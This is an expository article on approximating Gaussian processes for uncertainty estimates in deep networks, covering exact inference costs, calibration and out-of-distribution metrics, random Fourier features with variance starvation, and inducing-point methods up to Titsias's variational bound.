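# Random Fourier features and inducing points as Gaussian process approximations for uncertainty in deep networks

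## Gaussian processes, calibration and the cost of exact inference

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, used for regression and classification when each prediction needs a measure of uncertainty. Given inputs with known outputs, a GP predicts a value and a variance at any new input, and the variance grows as the new input moves away from the known ones. An ordinary neural network does not have this property built in, and an image classifier can assign 99% probability to one label for a picture unlike anything in its training set. One remedy is to place a GP on top of features computed by the network. However, exact GP inference takes time cubic in the number of training points, N. Researchers mostly reduce this time in one of two ways. Random Fourier features approximate the GP with a linear model on D random cosine functions, while inducing points summarise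 the training set with M representative inputs.

### Prior, kernel and posterior

The formal definition is short. A random function f is a GP if its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function (usually zero) and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), pin the distribution down completely. The most common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the squared exponential:

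$$k(x, x') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The amplitude $a^2$ is the prior variance of f at any single input. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation between two function values falls as their inputs move apart. The correlation is 0.61 for inputs one length scale apart, 0.14 for two and 0.01 for three, so functions with a longer length scale tend to vary more slowly.

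Now suppose we have N noisy measurements $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Under the prior, the measurements and the unknown value $f(x_*)$ at a new input are jointly Gaussian, so the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on the other gives the posterior, as Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, sets out. With a zero prior mean it is

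$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $K_{XX}$ is the N × N matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ is the vector of kernel values between the new input and each training input. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured outputs. The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the data. For a fixed kernel, it depends on the training inputs but not on the outputs y.

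For example, suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 0, with amplitude 1, length scale 1 and noise variance 0.1. The matrix to invert is then the single number 1.1, the mean is k(x, 0)/1.1 and the variance is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.1.

| New input x | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

At two length scales from the only data point, the GP has nearly returned to its prior. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call this property distance awareness. They define a model as distance aware if some summary of its prediction, such as the variance or the entropy, is a monotonic function of the distance between the input and the training data. They also argue, by considering the worst case for inputs outside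 the training domain, that good uncertainty estimates require this property.

"Far" only means something relative to the length scale. Set $\ell$ to 10 in the same example and the variance at x = 2 falls from 0.98 to 0.13. So a GP with a badly chosen length scale can be confidently wrong too, and the usual way to choose is to maximise the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability of the observed outputs with f averaged out:

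$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top C^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det C - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad C = K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I$$

The first term rewards fit and the second penalises flexibility.

The example also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as more data arrive, while aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the measurements. At x = 0 the variance of f is 0.09 (epistemic), but a fresh measurement there would have variance 0.19, because the noise adds 0.1 (aleatoric). After ten measurements at x = 0, the variance of f drops to 0.01 and the noise variance stays at 0.1. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split depends on the model. If the model gains an input variable that predicts part of the noise, some of the aleatoric uncertainty becomes reducible.

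### What exact inference costs

Instead of inverting $K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I$, standard software computes its Cholesky factorisation $LL^\top$, with $L$ lower triangular, and then solves triangular systems. The factorisation takes time proportional to $N^3$ and memory proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight and the memory by four. Computing the variance at each new input then requires another triangular solve, which takes time of order $N^2$.

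Exact inference is practical for small N. In *Performance-Portable Exact Gaussian Process Regression in Python via SYCL and oneMath*, Strack, Graf and colleagues (2026) timed exact prediction with uncertainty on 16,384 training points and as many test points, using the same amplitude, length scale and noise as the example above. It took 0.86 seconds on an NVIDIA A30 data-centre GPU, 0.75 seconds on an AMD MI210 and 3.43 seconds on 48 CPU cores. However, they held the kernel's parameters fixed, and fitting the length scale by gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood needs a new factorisation at every step.

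With a million training points, the kernel matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up 8 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Four-byte numbers halve that, at some risk to numerical stability. Factorisation would take about 227,000 times as long as with 16,384 points, so the A30's 0.81 seconds would become roughly two days, if any GPU could hold the matrix.

The conjugate gradient method can solve the linear system without storing the kernel matrix. It repeatedly multiplies by the matrix, and software can compute each product in slices, discarding each slice after use. Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, used this on eight GPUs to train on more than a million points, where exact GPs had previously stopped at around ten thousand. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025), in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*,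 used another iterative solver to compute the posterior mean for 331 million New York taxi rides. The mean requires one linear solve for the whole dataset, but the uncertainty requires many. They could not evaluate the uncertainty at that size because the 64 posterior samples they had used for it on smaller datasets did not fit in memory.

Lin distinguishes iterative solvers, which do approximate computation in the exact model, from many other scalable methods, which compute with an approximate model. The exact model often predicts better. Wang and colleagues found that it frequently cut root-mean-square error by more than half compared with popular approximations on regression benchmarks, and Rathore and colleagues also consider inducing points often inferior to exact inference. Both groups build iterative solvers and test them on regression datasets with fixed inputs. Exact inference is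 harder for a GP on top of a network, because the features change with every training step and so does the kernel matrix. At prediction time, an exact GP must also compare each new input with all N stored ones, which is a lot of computation for a method that should add little to one forward pass.

### Class labels need a further approximation

The closed-form posterior depends on Gaussian noise, because a Gaussian prior times a Gaussian likelihood is again Gaussian. A GP classifier with K classes has K latent functions, one logit per class. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a label is therefore not a Gaussian function of the logits, so the posterior is not Gaussian and the closed form does not apply to classification.

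Suppose the one-observation example is now a two-class problem in which the training point at x = 0 has label 1, and the probability of that label is the logistic function of a single logit with prior variance 1. Numerical integration gives a slightly skewed posterior at x = 0 with mean 0.41 and variance 0.83. The variance was 0.09 in the earlier example because one precise measurement constrains a value far more than one label constrains a logit. With N training points, the integral has at least N dimensions, so numerical integration becomes infeasible as N grows.

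The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian there, taking the covariance from the curvature. In the toy case it gives a centre of 0.40 and a variance of 0.81, close to the exact values. The main alternative is variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a family of Gaussians to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a trainable lower bound on the log probability of the data. Both methods leave a second integral, because the predicted class probabilities are the average of the softmax over the Gaussian logits. Practitioners approximate it by sampling logits or by using a formula that rescales them according to their variance.

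Having many classes also makes the size problem worse. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024), the computation needed for Bayesian inference in a linearised network (one replaced by its first-order expansion around the trained weights) grows with the cube of either the number of weights or the number of observations times the number of outputs. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, observations times outputs is 1.2 billion.

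### Why softmax confidence is not distance aware

An ordinary classifier also ends in a softmax, so it already produces a probability for every label. Its last layer computes the logit of class c as $h(x)^\top \beta_c$, where h(x) is the vector of d features and $\beta_c$ is a learned weight vector. The log-odds between classes c and c′ are then $h(x)^\top(\beta_c - \beta_{c'})$, which is proportional to the distance of h(x) from the boundary where the two classes tie. This expression has no term for the location of the training data.

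A classifier on a line, trained on points around −1 for one class and +1 for the other, might learn a logit of 2x. Its confidence would then be 88% at x = 1 and 99.9999998% at x = 10, where it has no training data. The confidence of a GP classifier with an RBF kernel would fall back towards 50% there.

Deep networks with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) are piecewise linear. A lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that as one scales up an input, a single affine function eventually describes the network. Beyond that point, the gaps between logits generally grow in proportion to the scaling, and the softmax probability of one class tends to 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions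 far away from the training data* that this happens almost always.

It is less clear how much this matters on real images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) finds that softmax confidence is unreliable in low dimensions but does moderately well at detecting unfamiliar images on common vision benchmarks. Photographs of unfamiliar objects are much less extreme than inputs scaled up by a factor of a thousand, and many land near a decision boundary, where softmax confidence is low. Plain softmax is therefore a serious baseline, and experiments are needed to show that a GP layer outperforms it.

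### How to score an uncertainty

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, a calibrated classifier gets 80% right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

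A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, but the value depends on the binning, and a predictor can easily score well without making useful predictions. Liu and colleagues describe one that ignores its input and always outputs the overall label frequencies. With ten equally common classes, it assigns each a probability of 10%, is right 10% of the time, and has an ECE of zero.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids that problem. It is the average of −log p over the test set, where p is the probability the model assigned to the true label. The useless predictor scores 2.30. A prediction scores 0.11 if it assigned the true label a probability of 90% and 4.6 if it assigned 1%, so NLL penalises confident errors heavily. NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise it in expectation.

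Even so, a good test NLL gives little information about how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, because the test set normally comes from the same source as the training set. Cutting the example GP's variance to 0.001 everywhere beyond x = 5 would not change the NLL if no test point lies there. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call in-distribution calibration a weak predictor of behaviour when the data shift.

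Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a model is more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Each input gets an uncertainty score, such as the predictive variance, and the scores for familiar test inputs are compared with those for inputs from a foreign dataset. For example, the familiar inputs could be CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and the foreign ones SVHN photographs of house numbers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every variance by ten leaves it unchanged but could make the negative log-likelihood much worse. The result applies only to the foreign dataset used, and a model that separates house numbers from animals may do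 poorly on unfamiliar animals.

These methods are usually compared with the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies of a network trained from different random starts. Where the copies disagree, the ensemble is uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the de facto gold standard, typically with five members, which takes five times the storage and five times the computation for training and prediction. They also report that its advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every member is overconfident far from the data, the averaged prediction will be too.

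## How random Fourier features work and how large their error is

Exact GP inference is slow because the kernel links every training point to every other one. A linear model on D features is much faster to fit because it summarizes the inputs in a D × D matrix. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht proposed approximating a kernel method with a linear model. They map each input x to a vector φ(x) of D random cosines, chosen so that φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is close to k(x, x′), and fit the linear model to these vectors. They measured prediction error and computing time on regression and classification tasks. A GP also needs a variance, which this method approximates less well than the mean.

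### From a kernel to random cosines

The method applies to stationary kernels, which depend on two inputs only through their difference Δ = x − x′. The RBF kernel is one. Bochner's theorem says that a continuous function k(Δ) with k(0) = 1 is a valid stationary kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution p(ω) over frequency vectors. For a real-valued kernel this amounts to

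$$k(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p}\left[\cos(\omega^\top \Delta)\right]$$

So a kernel value is an average of cosines, and we can estimate it by sampling. For the RBF kernel, p is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/ℓ in each coordinate. If we draw many values of ω from a standard normal distribution and average cos(ω), we get about 0.61, which is the correlation between inputs one length scale apart. For the rougher kernel exp(−‖Δ‖₁), p is a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails and so produces high frequencies more often.

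To build the features, draw D frequencies ω_j from p and D phases b_j uniformly from [0, 2π], and set

$$\phi_j(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_j^\top x + b_j)$$

The inner product of two such vectors is an unbiased estimate of the kernel, and the proof takes two lines. By the product formula for cosines,

$$2\cos(\omega^\top x + b)\cos(\omega^\top x' + b) = \cos(\omega^\top(x - x')) + \cos(\omega^\top(x + x') + 2b)$$

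The last term averages to zero over the phase b for any inputs. The other term averages to k(x − x′) over ω, by Bochner's theorem. Averaging D such products leaves the expectation unchanged and divides the variance by D.

A second version of the map uses a sine and a cosine for each of D/2 frequencies, with no phases. Since sin α sin β + cos α cos β = cos(α − β), the unwanted term does not appear. For a kernel with amplitude a, every feature is multiplied by a; below, a is 1.

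### The Gaussian process becomes Bayesian linear regression

Put an independent standard normal prior on each of D weights and let f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw. The covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is then φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), so f is a GP whose kernel approximates k. This is the weight-space view, and it moves inference from N function values to D weights. Write Φ for the N × D matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training inputs. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior over the weights is Gaussian with

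$$\mu_w = (\Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y, \qquad \Sigma_w = \sigma^2(\Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$$

and the prediction at x has mean φ(x)ᵀμ_w and variance φ(x)ᵀΣ_wφ(x).

Forming ΦᵀΦ takes time of order ND², and factorising it takes time of order D³. With a million points and D = 1,024, ND² is about 10¹², while N³ is 10¹⁸. ΦᵀΦ takes up 8 megabytes, compared with 8 terabytes for the exact kernel matrix. Once the features are computed, predicting at a new input takes D operations for the mean and D² for the variance, regardless of N.

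The matrix ΦᵀΦ is also a sum over training points, so a program can build it in batches or update the posterior in O(D²) time after each new observation. A single draw of the weights also defines a whole function. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* that we can evaluate and differentiate this function anywhere, whereas the standard way of sampling an exact GP takes time cubic in the number of test locations.

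Learning the length scale ℓ is less convenient. Each new value rescales every frequency, which requires recomputing the features for the whole training set and repeating the factorisation.

### How far the approximate kernel is from the exact one

Both maps are unbiased, so their whole error is sampling variance. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, worked it out for D features in total:

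$$\text{sine-cosine pairs:}\quad \frac{1}{D}\left[1 + k(2\Delta) - 2k(\Delta)^2\right]$$

$$\text{random phases:}\quad \frac{1}{D}\left[1 + \tfrac{1}{2}k(2\Delta) - k(\Delta)^2\right]$$

For the RBF kernel k(2Δ) equals k(Δ)⁴, and the variance for pairs simplifies to (1 − k(Δ)²)²/D. This is below the random-phase variance at every distance. With D = 1,024 the standard errors are:

| Distance in length scales | Exact kernel | Standard error, pairs | Standard error, random phases |
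|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

With random phases, even the prior variance at a single point is off by about 2%. The choice between the maps got little attention for years. Sutherland and Schneider looked at the first 100 papers citing the method. Of these, 15 used sine-cosine pairs or an equivalent, 14 used random phases, and none discussed the choice. The three machine learning libraries they knew of all used random phases.

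The bottom of the table matters more for uncertainty. Two unrelated points should have a correlation of zero, but the approximation gives them about ±0.03, however far apart they are. Halving this error takes four times as many features. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025) measured the same 1/√D rate in one dimension for between 50 and 10,000 features, repeating each approximation 1,000 times.

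These are errors for one pair of points, and a dataset has many pairs. A uniform bound covers all of them at once. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates and lie in a region of diameter R. (When the GP sits on a neural network, d is the width of the network's feature vector.) For the paired map and the RBF kernel, Sutherland and Schneider's version of Rahimi and Recht's bound is

$$\Pr\left(\sup_{x,x'} |\phi(x)^\top\phi(x') - k(x,x')| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 66\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,R}{\ell\,\varepsilon}\right)^2 \exp\left(-\frac{D\varepsilon^2}{8(d+2)}\right)$$

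when ε is no larger than √d R/ℓ. The proof covers the set of possible differences Δ with small balls, bounds the error at each centre, and then bounds how quickly the error can change between centres. The original constant was 256.

A sharper form of the bound, which uses the variance above, requires about 85,000 features for d = 10, a region ten length scales across, a maximum error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. With d = 640, a plausible width for the last hidden layer of an image classifier, it requires about 6 million. In practice people use fewer, and the bound is very loose, because at D = 85,000 the standard error for a single pair is 0.0034, which puts an error of 0.1 at 29 standard errors from zero. The bound is still useful for showing that D grows like d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

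In practice, a few hundred features can be enough for accuracy. With 300 to 500 frequencies, Rahimi and Recht matched or beat published results for exact support vector machines on three datasets of up to 32,000 points. On a fourth, Forest Cover, with 522,000 points, 5,000 frequencies gave 11.6% error, against 2.2% for the exact machine. They attributed the higher error to the need for memorisation on this dataset, where the exact machine needs a large share of the training points and smooth global cosines represent local exceptions poorly.

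A small kernel error also doesn't guarantee a small posterior error. The posterior depends on the inverse of K + σ²I, and if the approximate kernel matrix differs from the exact one by E, the two inverses can differ by as much as ‖E‖/σ⁴. With a noise variance of 0.1, this bound is 100‖E‖, and ‖E‖ itself can grow in proportion to N. So with D fixed, more data can make the approximate posterior worse.

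### Why the variance starves

In *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) called this failure variance starvation. They had seen the uncertainty estimates of a model with 1,000 Fourier features get worse as they added observations. We can derive most of the failure from the weight posterior.

Let λ₁, …, λ_D be the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ. Each one measures how strongly the training data excite one direction in weight space. The posterior variance of the weight along direction j is σ²/(λ_j + σ²), so it is 1 for a direction that the data leave alone and close to 0 for one that they excite strongly. Define the effective dimension as the number of directions that the data have pinned down, counting partial cases fractionally:

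$$D_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \sigma^2}$$

It can't exceed N or D. If we average the predictive variance φ(x)ᵀΣ_wφ(x) over the training inputs, the sum collapses to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v(x_i) = \frac{\sigma^2 D_{\text{eff}}}{N} \le \frac{\sigma^2 D}{N}$$

Uncertainty at the training inputs should shrink as data accumulate, as it does in the exact GP.

The trouble is at the other inputs. With the paired map φ(x) has length 1 for every x, so

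$$v(x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_{\min} + \sigma^2}$$

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. This holds for every x in the whole space, including inputs a thousand length scales from any data. Once the data excite all D directions, λ_min grows in proportion to N, and the variance goes to zero everywhere. The exact GP's variance at a distant input stays at 1 no matter how many points one collects elsewhere.

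The bound is a worst case, and an average is more informative. Take a region much wider than the one the data occupy. Over such a region cosines of different frequencies average out against one another, and each feature has a mean square of 1/D. The average variance there is therefore

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_j + \sigma^2} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{D}$$

Each direction that the data determine removes 1/D of the variance everywhere, including at inputs the data give no information about. As Antorán Cabiscol notes, the exact GP in effect has infinitely many features, so it can't run out of them.

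How quickly starvation sets in depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decay. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and normally distributed with a standard deviation of three length scales, and the noise variance is 0.1. The RBF kernel's eigenvalues then have a closed form, and each is 0.72 times the one before, so the data must grow by about 39% to pin down one more direction. A thousand points pin down about 24 directions and a million points about 45. With D = 1,024, the average variance far from the data is still 0.98 with a thousand points and 0.96 with a million.

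When the inputs have five coordinates with equal spread, the random frequencies are mostly far apart, so the features are nearly uncorrelated over the data and the eigenvalues are all about N/D. With 100,000 points, N/D is about 98, and the variance far from the data is about 0.001, compared with 1 for the exact GP. Short length scales and low noise have a similar effect because they also raise the effective dimension.

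Low-dimensional problems aren't entirely safe, even if the one-dimensional numbers make them look so. Wang and colleagues define starvation as a variance that is too small relative to the mean, but the mean can also be wrong. An exact posterior mean is a weighted sum of N kernel functions, each of which decays with distance from its training point. In the approximation, each term has an error of about 0.03 at any distance, and the N errors add up. The predicted mean then fluctuates in regions where it should be zero, and the variance doesn't account for the fluctuations. Wilson and colleagues explain that the Fourier basis is efficient for the prior, which looks the same everywhere, but not for the posterior, which depends on where the data are.

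Variance starvation can also occur with other finite sets of features. *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2019) describes it for features built from inducing points. It occurs there because φ(x)ᵀφ(x) falls below k(x, x) away from the inducing points, and one can repair it by putting the exact k(x, x) back into the variance formula. This repair does not help with Fourier features, because their φ(x)ᵀφ(x) already equals k(x, x), exactly for sine-cosine pairs and on average for cosines with random phases. Their error is in how much the formula subtracts from k(x, x).

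### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use more features. Wang and colleagues note that the number of features needed for a good approximation generally grows with the number of observations, which reduces the computational saving because computation grows with D² and D³. Most other proposals choose the frequencies better.

**Orthogonal features.** Independent draws of ω cluster by chance, so some features are nearly redundant while parts of the frequency space stay empty. Orthogonal random features lower the kernel error for a given D by using frequency vectors at right angles to one another, in blocks of d. *Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* (Liu, Song and Djurić, 2026) describes how rescaling each direction by an independent random length preserves the kernel, because each frequency keeps its original Gaussian distribution. A structured version replaces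 the dense orthogonal matrices with fast transforms and keeps the accuracy. The starvation argument still applies, because D is finite and the data can span all D feature dimensions.

Quadrature features replace sampling with a numerical integration rule, which fixes the frequencies and gives each a weight. In low dimensions the error falls much faster than 1/√D. Calandriello and colleagues cite a proof that such features are accurate enough to give a GP-based optimiser guarantees that plain random features had lacked. However, the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension d. The rule in Li, Balakirsky and Mak (2023), *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, needs (2L)ᵈ/2 points for L nodes per coordinate. With L = 5 that is 50 points for d = 2, 50,000 for d = 5 and 5 billion for d = 10, so the rule is impractical for a network's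 feature vector unless the kernel splits into low-dimensional parts. Standard rules also lose accuracy at short length scales, because they fit a polynomial to an integrand that oscillates faster as the length scale shrinks. With few features they can suffer variance starvation as well. Li and colleagues fit cosines instead, which improves accuracy at short length scales but does not reduce the number of points needed in high dimensions.

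A sparse spectrum GP optimises the frequencies along with the length scale. It needs fewer features because it fits the frequencies to structure in the data, but it no longer approximates the original kernel and can overfit when there are many free frequencies. To address the overfitting, Gal and Turner (2015) put a variational distribution over the frequencies and averaged predictions over it.

This averaging also helps far from the data. If a frequency has posterior standard deviation s, then at distance r from the data its phase is uncertain by s·r radians, and the average of the cosine shrinks by a factor of exp(−(sr)²/2), which is 0.01 when s·r = 3. So the mean falls back to zero, and the variation between frequency draws adds to the variance. But s gets smaller as data accumulate, so the recovery may start many length scales further out than in the exact GP. *Variational Fourier features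 for Gaussian processes* (2016) instead keeps the original kernel and uses Fourier components in the role of inducing points, because the result then converges to the true posterior as their number grows. Neither sparse spectrum GPs nor Gal and Turner's method has that property.

**Variational orthogonal features.** Liu and colleagues learn the frequencies from streaming data while encouraging them to be orthogonal. Their prior on the frequencies is proportional to a determinant that is zero when two frequencies point the same way, multiplied by a Gaussian term that limits their size. They show that a common training penalty, the squared distance of ΩᵀΩ from the identity (where the columns of Ω are the frequencies), is a second-order approximation to the ELBO under this prior. After each observation, the method updates the weights exactly and then takes a gradient step on the frequencies,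 with computation that grows with D².

On 6.86 million flight records, training on the first 80% and testing on the rest with 100 features, it reached a normalised error of 0.23 and an NLL of 3.68. The best online baseline, which used inducing points, had 0.49 and 4.12. On four smaller regression datasets the picture is more mixed:

- Error was the lowest or tied for lowest on all four, but a Bayesian inducing-point method had the better NLL on all four, by 0.02 to 0.12.
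- On one dataset, Kin8nm, the method cut error by more than half relative to fixed orthogonal features (0.28 against 0.61). But a GP with ordinary independent random features scored 0.30 on the same data, so most of that gap probably comes from the baseline's non-GP predictor and not from the frequencies.

The theory also assumes no more features than input coordinates. The flight data have 20 coordinates and the model has 100 features, so here the penalty is only a stand-in for the prior. The prior implies a different kernel, the "Mexican hat", which suppresses slow trends. The weights are also starved of variance, because with 5.5 million training points and 100 features, the formula above puts their average variance at the training inputs below 0.002% of the noise variance. The uncertainty on the flight data is therefore almost entirely noise plus whatever spread remains in the frequencies.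 The test set comes from the same stream as the training data, so it doesn't test how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

**Pathwise conditioning.** Wilson and colleagues get rid of starvation by using Fourier features only for the job they do well. They start from an identity, known in geostatistics as Matheron's rule, which writes a posterior sample as a prior sample plus a correction:

$$f_{\text{post}}(x) = f(x) + k_*^\top(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - f(X) - \varepsilon)$$

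Here f(X) is the prior sample's values at the training inputs and ε is a draw of the noise. The method uses random Fourier features for f and the exact kernel for the correction. Far from the data, k_* is zero, so the correction vanishes and the sample is a draw from the prior, with the prior's full variance. Do and colleagues found that this method's error stayed small as N grew, while the error of plain Fourier features rose.

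However, the correction again requires solving an N × N linear system, and it produces samples, so the variance must be estimated from many of them. Wilson and colleagues reduce the linear system by conditioning on the function's values at M inducing points instead of on all N observations, so the matrix to factorise is M × M.

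## How inducing points work and how large their error is

Random Fourier features depend only on the kernel, so a fixed number of them has to cover the whole input space, and they become too few as data accumulate. Inducing points concentrate the approximation where the data are. The method summarizes the N training points by the function's values at M chosen inputs, where M is usually much smaller than N. Far from these inputs, the predictive variance returns to the prior variance, however much data there is. The errors appear at and between the inducing points, and their size depends on how much of the prior variance the M values explain.

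### What M function values explain

Write Z for the M inducing inputs and u = f(Z) for the function values there. Under the prior, u and f(x) are jointly Gaussian for any x, so the usual conditioning rule gives

$$f(x)\mid u \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(k_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}u,\;\; k(x,x) - q(x,x)\big), \qquad q(x,x') = k_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_Z(x')$$

Here $k_Z(x)$ holds the kernel values between x and the inducing inputs, and $K_{ZZ}$ holds those among the inducing inputs. This is the exact GP posterior when u is treated as noise-free measurements. The prior variance k(x, x) is therefore the sum of q(x, x), which u explains, and the residual variance r(x) = k(x, x) − q(x, x), which would remain even if we knew u exactly.

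With a single inducing point at 0 and an RBF kernel of amplitude 1 and length scale 1, the residual variance is 1 − exp(−x²). It is 0 at the inducing point, 0.63 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away.

The model is still exact, because averaging over u gives back the original prior. The approximation comes from assuming that the training and test values depend on each other only through u.

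### Early methods changed the model

In *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (2005), Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen showed that the methods of the time all performed exact inference under an altered prior and differed in how they treated the residual variance. Let Q be the N × N matrix with entries q(x_i, x_j). Its rank is at most M, so solving a system in Q + σ²I reduces to factorising an M × M matrix. Training takes O(NM²) time, and each prediction takes O(M) time for the mean and O(M²) for the variance.

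The simplest method, the subset of regressors, drops the residual variance everywhere and uses q as the kernel. The deterministic training conditional (DTC) drops it at the training inputs but keeps it at new inputs, which gives the same mean as the subset of regressors but a larger variance. The fully independent training conditional (FITC) also keeps it at the training inputs but treats it there as independent noise, so observation i has noise variance σ² + r(x_i). Snelson and Ghahramani proposed FITC in *Sparse Gaussian Processes using Pseudo-inputs* (2006). They learned the positions of the inducing inputs by gradient descent, together with the kernel parameters, instead of picking the inputs from the training set.

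A two-point dataset is enough to tell these methods apart. Suppose we measure y = 1 at x = −1 and again at x = 1, with noise variance 0.1, and put one inducing point at 0. The variances of f are:

| New input x | Exact GP | Subset of regressors | DTC | FITC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The subset of regressors gives f(3) almost no variance, even though it has no data there. DTC and FITC recover the prior variance at that point, but their variance is far too large at x = 1, where we have a measurement, because it cannot fall below the residual variance of 0.63 however much data we collect there. DTC's variance is also too small at the inducing point. It treats both measurements as direct readings of a scaled f(0), and its mean there is 1.45, against an exact 0.98. FITC assumes more noise in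 those measurements, and its mean of 0.83 is closer. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) also argues that FITC's predictive formula is the more accurate of the two for a given set of inducing points.

Choosing the inducing inputs Z by maximising an altered model's own marginal likelihood can overfit, because it treats Z as extra kernel parameters. In the example, the log marginal likelihood is −2.74 for the exact model, −1.79 for DTC and −2.56 for FITC. Both altered models score higher than the exact model, so maximising either objective need not recover the exact answer.

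In *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016) started FITC with an inducing point on each of 100 training inputs, where it is exact and the negative log marginal likelihood is 33.89. Further optimisation lowered this to 28.39 by placing inducing points on top of each other, which moved the model away from the exact posterior.

### A bound that keeps the model

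Titsias (2009), in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, left the prior and the likelihood alone and approximated the posterior instead. The approximation is q(f, u) = p(f | u) q(u). The data can change the distribution of u in any way, and the rest of the function follows from u by the prior conditional. Putting this into the ELBO gives

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(y\mid f)\,p(f\mid u)\,p(u)}{p(f\mid u)\,q(u)}\right]$$

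The factor p(f | u) appears above and below the line and cancels, and with it goes the only expensive N × N matrix. For Gaussian noise we can then average log p(y_i | f(x_i)) over the residual uncertainty given u. This leaves the log density at the conditional mean, minus r(x_i)/2σ². The best q(u) is Gaussian and has a closed form, and substituting it gives

$$\mathcal{F} = \log \mathcal{N}(y \mid 0,\, Q + \sigma^2 I) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i)$$

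The first term is DTC's objective, and the predictions are also the same as DTC's. The second term penalizes the total residual variance at the training inputs. DTC's objective can exceed the true log marginal likelihood, and adding this penalty prevents that.

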